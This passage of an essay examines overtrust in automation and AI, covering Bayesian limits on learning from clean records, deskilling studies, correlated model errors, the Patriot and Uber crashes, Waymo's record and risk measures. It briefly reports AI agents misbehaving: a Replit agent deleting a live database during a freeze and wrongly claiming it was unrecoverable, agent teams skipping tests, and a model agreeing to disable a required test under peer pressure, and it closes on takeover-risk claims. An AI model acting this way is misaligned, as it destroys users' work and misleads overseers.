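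Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in 2019. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement, and experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people.

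Differences in what the participants had seen explain much of the conflict. In the 2019 experiments, participants had no record of the algorithm's mistakes and gave it the benefit of the doubt. In the 2015 experiments, participants saw the model's mistakes and judged it more harshly for them than they judged a person. People seem to trust a machine a good deal at first, but lose that trust quickly when they see it make mistakes.

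The robot experiment doesn't fit this neatly, since half the participants had just seen the robot fail. But they had to decide at once, in smoke, with no other adviser, whereas the forecasters had time to compare two track records and choose between them. In complacency experiments, the machine is already in place and nobody asks the participants whether to keep it, so the only thing that varies is how often they check it. A person could refuse to buy a system after seeing one bad answer, yet stop checking the same system within an hour if an employer installed it.

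### What a clean record teaches

If seeing errors destroys trust, experience probably corrects overtrust eventually when the errors are common. But most users never see a rare error, so experience can't correct their overtrust in rare situations.

Suppose a user wonders whether an assistant is flawless or blunders with probability q on each use. After n uses without a blunder, the odds that it is the flawed kind change by a simple factor:

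$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (1-q)^n$$

If a flaw would cause a failure in 1 in 20 uses, then 200 uses without a failure multiply the odds that the flaw exists by about 0.00004, and the user can safely dismiss the possibility. If it would cause a failure in only 1 in 10,000 uses, the same 200 uses multiply the odds by 0.98. A user who initially thought the flaw was 50% likely should now think it is 49.5% likely. The user has learned a lot about common failures and almost nothing about rare ones, but can easily feel that the 200 uses are good evidence against both.

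Suppose 1,000 people each use the flawed assistant 200 times. About 20 of them will encounter a blunder. If they notice it, they may react like the forecasters in the 2015 experiments and abandon a tool that is better than the alternative. The other 980 will have seen no blunders and will probably check the assistant's work a little less each month. Neither group's trust matches the assistant's real performance, even though both are judging from their own experience.

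When users check less, they also lose evidence that would show them the mistake. By Chow's rule, a $5 check that would prevent a $1,000 loss is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 1 in 200. A user who sees no errors in 200 uses and concludes that the chance is lower than that will stop checking, which is reasonable on those figures. But a rare error may cost far more than $1,000, and the user can't learn that from the first 200 uses. Once the checks stop, the user learns only of errors that come to light some other way, which may take years for a missed tumour.

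## What happens when a rare failure meets people who trust the machine?

When people trust a machine, they check it less, so they miss a larger share of its errors. But people often trust a machine more because it has improved and makes errors less often. Whether the total number of missed errors rises or falls depends largely on how much more people use the machine.

Suppose people use an assistant 10,000 times in its first year. It makes an error once in 100 uses, and users catch 80% of the errors. Some years later, people use a better version a million times a year. It makes an error once in 10,000 uses, but users catch only 20% of the errors.

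| | Uses | Errors | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Later | 1,000,000 | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| Later, if people still caught 80% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Later, if use had not grown | 10,000 | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |

The machine has become 100 times more reliable, yet four times as many errors get through. In the terms of the formula for expected loss,

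$$\frac{\text{uncaught later}}{\text{uncaught at first}} = \frac{N_2}{N_1}\times\frac{q_2}{q_1}\times\frac{1-c_2}{1-c_1} = 100\times\frac{1}{100}\times 4 = 4$$

The growth in use exactly cancels the gain in reliability, so the decline in checking accounts for the whole increase. Each use is still safer than before, since the chance of an uncaught error falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 12,500. If use didn't grow, uncaught errors would fall from 20 to about one. The total rises only if use grows more than 25-fold.

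A decline in checking can do only limited damage by itself. People who miss 20% of errors can at most miss all of them, which is five times as many. So if use stays the same, a machine that becomes more than five times as reliable leaves fewer uncaught errors, however careless its users become. The possible increase is much larger for people who catch 99% of errors, because they could end up missing 100 times as many.

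Use of AI has certainly grown fast, as assumed. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more in early 2026. The assumed fall in the catch rate is less certain. The ideal searcher in the last section's example, who missed 51% of errors when they were one in 100, would miss 94% at one in 10,000. A catch rate of 20% for very rare errors is therefore plausible, though a person who knows that a miss would be a disaster may do much better.

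The comparison also assumes that every uncaught error does the same amount of harm. If people give the machine more important work because it is better, and an uncaught error then does ten times as much harm, the expected harm rises 40-fold instead of fourfold. An error may also do more harm because the people who have to deal with it are out of practice.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft. A designer who considers human operators unreliable tries to automate their work but can't work out how to automate all of it. The operators are left with the hardest part of the job, which includes taking over when something goes wrong, and they no longer do the easy work that kept them in practice.

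Bainbridge gives the example of changing the settings of an industrial process. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. After years of watching a computer do this, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. This is a problem because operators usually take over when the process is already going wrong, and controlling it then requires more skill than usual.

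Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who takes over suddenly from a computer has no time to do so. The computer may also have hidden the trouble by compensating for it. An autopilot, for example, can hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on the wings, correcting a little more each minute, until it reaches its limit and leaves the pilot with a plane that is hard to control.

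Bainbridge also claimed, probably too strongly, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for rare faults for more than about half an hour. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people whose only task was monitoring noticed failures very efficiently, although their sessions lasted just half an hour each. Bainbridge's more convincing observation is that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, which their successors will never have the chance to do. A hospital that introduces AI today has radiologists who learned to read scans without it, so its early results may not predict how well the next generation will catch the machine's errors.

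### Do people recover worse from failures of better automation?

The *lumberjack effect* is a prediction from human-factors research that the more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the prediction. They had tested it in 2014 by combining 18 experiments. In those experiments, more automation was associated with better routine performance and less work for the operator, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer awareness of what the system was doing.

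The first relationship was stronger than the second. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was 0.51, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.34 and came from only nine experiments. The harm seemed to grow sharply when the machine went from presenting information to choosing the action, where the second correlation reached −0.90. But that figure appears to rest on two experiments, so it is only suggestive.

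Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with professional operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulated failures, such as a valve that didn't close, were in the plant and not in the software helping the operators. They also pointed out that the study didn't measure routine performance, that it had only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

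The objection about the valve seems sound. Software that works properly ought to help people deal with a broken valve, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when the software is wrong, which is the case that matters for machine stupidity. But rejecting one study doesn't prove the other side right, and Wickens and colleagues concede that the question is still open for real workplaces.

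### Polyps and practice

The best-known evidence from a real workplace comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

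The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

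The result drew a lot of attention, but there are several reasons for doubt. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random to use AI or go without. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. The patients may therefore have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. If AI helps as much as trials suggest, that is odd, and it would make sense if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. (Budzyń and colleagues prefer another explanation, that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because they compare it with doctors whom AI has already made less careful.)

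The rate also fell much more among the five female doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 male doctors (from 25.2% to 22.4%). An unusually high starting rate will often fall by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination didn't change, though there were few of them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost clinical skill.

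A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations across the three phases. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and they were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

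The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss is temporary. Doctors might then be losing attention more than skill. That would reassure a hospital that plans to stop using AI, but it would be much less reassuring to one that plans to keep it, because its doctors will be using the software when it makes mistakes.

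### When the second opinion is wrong too

People who don't want to check a machine's answer themselves can ask another machine, which works well if the two make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer often lost the vote.

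Combining models does help with some work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which reviews the use of AI to write and test software, cites an experiment in which a vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining models helped less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. It also mentions evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, checking with a second model will be least useful for the errors the best models still make.

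Correlated errors don't necessarily mean that AI models share misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because the same surprising outcomes add to all three models' errors. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

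*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much we would expect independent models to agree. Suppose two models both answer 90 easy questions correctly, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each of ten hard questions right. On average, each model is right 95% of the time. Someone who multiplied their error rates would expect both to be wrong on 0.25% of questions, but the true figure is 2.5%. The gap arises because some questions are harder than others, not because the models have any special connection. Whatever the reason, a person who uses one model to check the other has a check ten times weaker than they would expect from multiplying the error rates.

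Shared errors can also increase the loss when many organisations use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which each decision-maker benefits from adopting the same scoring rule, but as a group they can end up worse off than if they had used separate, less accurate judgements. If one bank's software wrongly rejects a borrower, the borrower can try another bank. But if every bank uses the same software, they all reject the borrower, and none of them sees evidence of the mistake. Waymo's cars also got stuck at the same time in the San Francisco blackout.

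### Teams of AI agents

A company might instead give a task to a team of AI agents and hope they will catch one another's mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient.

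No agent or team could meet both targets. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between the targets, and the teams tended to favor keeping costs down. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and one and five points with the two least capable.

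The researchers used another model to read the records of what the agents did. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group does less because the others might act. Across all the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether an agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

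Each agent's behaviour was reasonable when considered alone, since a programmer told to write one module should probably not rewrite everyone else's. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably solve the problem. Skitka's group similarly found that pairs of students missed about as much as students working alone.

The study is weaker evidence about blunders than about priorities, because the task forced a trade-off and the teams may have thought low costs mattered more. The second task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the explanation based on testing and fixing held up consistently for only one model. All the models came from one company.

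Other models don't necessarily behave this way. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested models on checking the work logs of up to 16 teammates for misconduct. Gemini's Argon wrongly reported that all was well in 6% of runs with 16 teammates, but OpenAI's Astra and Sol checked every log every time. The study also found that group pressure could weaken a model's judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to switch off a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when at least four backed the request.

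### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system that uses radar and missiles to shoot down aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. On 2 April, another battery hit a US Navy Hornet, killing its pilot.

The designers had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it mostly encountered friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, counted nine enemy ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,500 flights for each attack. It pointed out that about 60 batteries could together have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen.

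The Tornado was descending towards its base when the battery's computer classified it as a radar-homing missile. According to the British inquiry, the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the jet's identification equipment had probably failed, so the battery got no reply to its identification signal. The crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. Their own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had focused on general threats and hadn't taught them to recognise false alarms.

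Trust clearly played a part. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and said its operators were trained to trust the software. But a more sceptical crew would still have had a minute to decide, with no transponder signal and no second source of information. The classification rules, the poor performance of the identification system and the decision to deploy a battery without its communications seem to have mattered at least as much as trust.

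### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An Uber test car, driving itself with an employee behind the wheel, hit and killed her.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the data on her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. By the time it registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to avoid her by braking. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to prevent the car from braking hard at false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

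Uber relied on the employee to handle the emergencies that its software wouldn't. The employee was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up too late. The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the staff in each car from two people to one.

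This case best illustrates a rare failure meeting someone who trusts the machine, and it closely matches Bainbridge's description. The operator had to sit through hours of driving in which the machine needed no help, then respond within seconds to something the machine had never handled. Watching television at the wheel was a serious fault, but Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop paying attention.

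### The bag of crisps

In October 2025, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County was sitting outside after football practice with an empty bag of Doritos. Gun-detection software from Omnilert, which monitored the school's cameras, flagged the bag as a possible weapon. Armed police arrived, made the student kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no gun.

The district said that its security staff looked at the alert, saw that there was no gun and cancelled it. It said the principal didn't realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said that its system had worked as intended, because it is meant to pass images to people for a quick check.

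A person did catch the error, but the correction didn't reach the people who needed it in time. The main failure was the school's handling of a cancelled alert, though the principal might have been slower to act on an unconfirmed report from a machine known for false alarms. The police were responding to a report of a gun and could not safely assume that the object was a snack.

### The deleted database

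In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Rabanser and colleagues list the deletion among recent cases of agents that had seemed capable in internal tests but failed in use.

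A freeze is an unusual situation for a coding agent, because most of its work is making changes and the right action here was to do nothing. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked after a query returned no data. That is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour even when the account is false. No public body investigated, so most of what is known comes from Lemkin's posts and Replit's response. It is also arguable whether this was a blunder, because the agent had received the instruction it broke.

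Lemkin had already caught the agent inventing data and had written the prohibition in capital letters, so he was not a naive user. His mistake was to rely on an instruction when only a technical barrier would have been enough. Replit had made the same mistake earlier by letting the agent change live data. Its chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. Misplaced trust mattered more after the deletion, when the agent told Lemkin the data could not be recovered. He believed it at first, but then tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

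## Should rare blunders count against a machine that is better on average?

Banning a machine after a shocking mistake makes people safer only if whatever replaces it makes fewer mistakes, or milder ones. The replacement is usually a person, and people blunder in rare situations too. Even Koopman, who is often critical of the driverless-car industry, writes that human drivers also have edge cases and find ways to muddle through. People also drive drunk, tired and distracted. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that is deadly.

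On this view, we should choose whichever has the smaller expected loss, the machine or the human. If that is the machine, refusing it harms more people than accepting it would. The people a machine spares are harder to see than the people it harms, because a pedestrian injured by a robotaxi appears in the news, while one who would have been hit by a tired driver never finds out.

### Waymo's crash record

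Waymo's researchers published the company's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention. It covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel and sorted the crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later study of crash types, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

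Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. The researchers left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. They also raised the human injury figure, because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

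These choices affect the result considerably. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, uses 1.27, a rate that covers the whole urbanised area and isn't corrected for unreported crashes. Because Waymo had to report even light scrapes, Teoh and colleagues read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This lowered Waymo's rate too. They found that Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, compared with 90% lower by Waymo's method.

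Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, over 50 million miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. But for crashes of all severities, the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 3% higher. Nearly half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Still, two groups using quite different methods both found a large advantage, and it seems unlikely that any reasonable benchmark would remove it.

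Both comparisons show an advantage only on ordinary streets. They exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that crash counts also leave out cars that drive past a school bus's stop arm or block emergency vehicles without hitting anyone.

There is also little evidence yet about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but we would expect only about one from human drivers over that distance, based on the rate in their data. Waymo says its total mileage is still too small to compare fatal crashes separately.

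### A randomised trial in breast screening

Self-driving cars and human drivers may travel in different places and at different times, and no benchmark adjusts for this perfectly. A Swedish trial of breast screening avoided the problem by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women who joined in 2021 and 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, an AI system sorted the mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists look for cancer.

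Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. The missed cancers, called *interval cancers* because doctors diagnose them between screening rounds, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% fall could be due to chance, as the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI if they could rule out a rise of 20%, and they could.

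*Sensitivity*, the share of cancers found, has to be read with care. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, puts the cancers found at screening at 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers to each gives

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55} \approx 80.5\% \qquad \frac{5.0}{5.0+1.76} \approx 74\%$$

Per 100,000 women, AI helped find 140 more cancers at screening, but there were only 21 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until the next screening. Finding a cancer early helps the patient if it would have become dangerous later, but otherwise harms her. The panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. It adds that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

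This is strong evidence that radiologists with this AI do at least as well, on average, as radiologists without it. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show how well the AI would do alone. The trial also would not have revealed a fault that affects every clinic at once, such as a bad software update, unless one had occurred during the trial.

### What waiting costs

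If a machine is already better than people on average, delaying its use harms people it would have protected. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and David Groves estimate how many lives might be lost if regulators held back driverless cars until they were nearly perfect. The report describes two of their 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and cover 80% of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach the same share of miles in 30 years, saving 580,000 lives by 2070.

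The early cars save few lives at first. American roads killed more than 37,000 people in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had covered 1% of the miles, they would have prevented about 37 of those deaths. The advantage of starting early comes from the decades in which the cars spread and improve, so it depends on the assumption that cars get better by driving on public roads. It held in the long run in every scenario the researchers tried, and Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that it also held in the short run in nearly all of them. But they chose the scenarios, and a policy of admitting cars that are 10% safer requires someone to measure a 10% difference before release, for which RAND concedes there is no accepted method. (RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband ran a driverless-vehicle company,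 and says that this had no influence on the report.)

Kalra also warned that one bad crash could provoke a backlash that halts the whole industry, so she thought the best time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Teoh and colleagues write that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise. Even so, RAND's own numbers suggest that early release would save more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47%. This assumes that the backlash would end driverless cars for good before they had saved anyone, and that waiting would carry no such risk.

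Estimates of the harm from delay no longer rest only on forecasts. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its fleet, then driving over four million miles a week, prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, taking the fleet off the road for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes if people drove the same miles themselves. They would probably drive fewer, because robotaxis travel some distance empty between passengers. But at the injury rates in the table, the benefit would disappear only if Waymo drove more than five miles for each human mile it replaced.

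### What an average can leave out

Some arguments for giving extra weight to disasters are arguments for calculating the average properly. When many robotaxis get stuck at once, as in the San Francisco blackout, they can hold up ambulances and do more harm than if each got stuck on a different day. That extra harm belongs in S, the loss from each failure. Someone who has included it and still wants to give the disaster extra weight must believe that a thousand deaths in one day are worse than a thousand spread over a year. This view has some merit, because a sudden loss can destroy a whole community or bankrupt the insurer that was supposed to pay for it, though each death is just as bad for the person who dies.

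Irreversible losses are a separate problem, because a good average is of little use to an institution that doesn't survive. A hospital with a 1% chance each year of a loss that closes it for good has only a 61% chance of still being open after 50 years, however well it does in a typical year. This argument doesn't by itself favour human drivers over self-driving cars, because road deaths are irreversible whether a person or a machine causes them, and so are the deaths that occur while the introduction of safer cars is delayed. It applies better to losses that remove the means of recovery, for example if a machine fails after the last people who could do its job have retired.

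An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but a child getting off a school bus hasn't agreed to share the road with one. Children haven't agreed to human drivers either, and on Waymo's figures bystanders have gained about as much as anyone, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. Teoh and colleagues had only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes to work with, too few to confirm this. Lack of consent would be a much stronger objection to a machine that prevented 100 deaths among its passengers but caused ten more among pedestrians. Pedestrians could reasonably reject such a machine even though it would reduce total deaths by 90.

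Finally, the measured average may be wrong because the worst events haven't happened yet. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Adkins said that we should judge driverless cars "by consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by a single viral video. That is good advice about ordinary crashes, but it is less helpful for an event that happens once in a century, since the data will most likely contain none.

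### A fleet with a common fault

Suppose human drivers in some city cause about 100 units of loss a year through many separate crashes. A driverless fleet that could replace them causes only 40 in an ordinary year. But there is a 1% chance each year of a fault in the software that all the cars share, and it would cost another 2,000. The fleet's expected loss is

$$40 + 0.01 \times 2{,}000 = 60$$

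which is well below 100.

*Expected shortfall* is a measure of how bad the bad years are. It is the average loss over the worst years, where the share of years that counts as "worst" is chosen in advance. If α is that share and ℓ(u) is the loss that a year exceeds with probability u, then

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \ell(u)\,du$$

For the worst 1% of years, the fleet's expected shortfall is 2,040, because those are exactly the years with the fault. The human figure is far lower, because independent crashes seldom all happen in the same year. If the crashes are independent and each counts as one unit of loss, the yearly total has a standard deviation of √100, or 10. The worst 1% of years on a bell curve average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean of 100, which gives about 127.

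The comparison changes with the share of years we look at. (For simplicity, the fleet's ordinary losses are exactly 40 every year.)

| Years included | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 60 |
| Worst half | 108 | 80 |
| Worst quarter | 113 | 120 |
| Worst 5% | 121 | 440 |
| Worst 1% | 127 | 2,040 |

Few people would judge a fleet by its worst years alone. A compromise is to give expected shortfall a weight w and the ordinary average the rest:

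$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,E[L] + w\,\mathrm{ES}_{1\%}$$

Human drivers then score 100 + 27w and the fleet 60 + 1,980w, where a lower score is better. The two are equal when w is about 2%. That is a larger weight on disasters than it looks, because the worst 1% of years are already in the average and w adds extra weight to those years alone. At 2%, a unit of loss in one of those years counts about three times as much as a unit in any other year. The fleet is therefore the better choice for someone who thinks a loss in a disaster is twice as bad as the same loss in an ordinary year, but not for someone who thinks it is four times as bad.

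### Facts and values

Measurement can't settle which of those two people is right. But their disagreement may not even arise, because they also need to know the chance of the fault. If it is above 3% a year instead of 1%, the fleet's expected loss exceeds 100, and it does more harm than human drivers even on average. Experience is a poor guide to that chance. A fleet with a 1% yearly chance of the fault has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a fleet with a 3% yearly chance has a 74% chance. In either case, the record after ten clean years would show an average loss of 40, and the company could truthfully say that its cars had done less than half the harm of human drivers.

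Much of the public argument is about facts, such as how likely a shared fault is, how many cars it would affect, and whether early release really makes the cars improve faster. People who disagree about these facts can share the same values. How much worse it is for losses to happen all at once depends partly on facts, such as whether ambulances and insurers could cope, and partly on values. Whether a lower total of losses can justify a higher risk for people who never agreed to it is entirely a question of values.

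The answer also depends on the standard of comparison. Teoh and colleagues point out that their human benchmark includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. It reflects how people do drive, though how well they could drive would be an equally legitimate standard. They write that a crash rate below their benchmark doesn't by itself make a driverless service "safe". Waymo likewise treats "safe enough" as a separate question, which it tries to settle before releasing each version of its software. Streetsblog USA would rather compare robotaxis with buses and trains, and cites an estimate by the transport researcher Todd Litman that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers.

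## Is machine stupidity a greater danger than machine intelligence?

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos says the problem is that computers are "too stupid" and have already taken over the world, whereas many people fear that they will become clever enough to do so. Mitchell repeats his remark in her 2019 book, and extracts on Goodreads show that she agreed with it. She put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "far down the list" of near-term worries. Mullainathan also feared machine stupidity more than machine intelligence.

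They claim that machines will blunder when people give them decisions beyond their competence, that these blunders will do harm sooner than superintelligence could, and that fear of superintelligence distracts people from them. Few people would now dispute that such blunders happen, and they did come sooner. The Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, and no AI system has yet taken control from humans. But the danger that comes sooner isn't necessarily greater, because a later one could do much more harm.

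The claim about distraction is harder to assess, because neither Domingos's remark nor Mitchell's passage includes any measurement of how people divide their attention. In her essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell gives a better reason to care about distraction. People who think of AI as a tool, or a "normal technology", might regulate it like medical devices or cars, while people who think of it as an agent that could go rogue might limit the computing power used to train it. But a government could do both, so one worry crowds out the other only if staff, money or political attention is short.

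### Christiano and Hinton's case

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that developers could make it safe. By September 2026, he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it very soon.

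Christiano told the audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover, he means that AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots", as humans do now, and nobody could stop them (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

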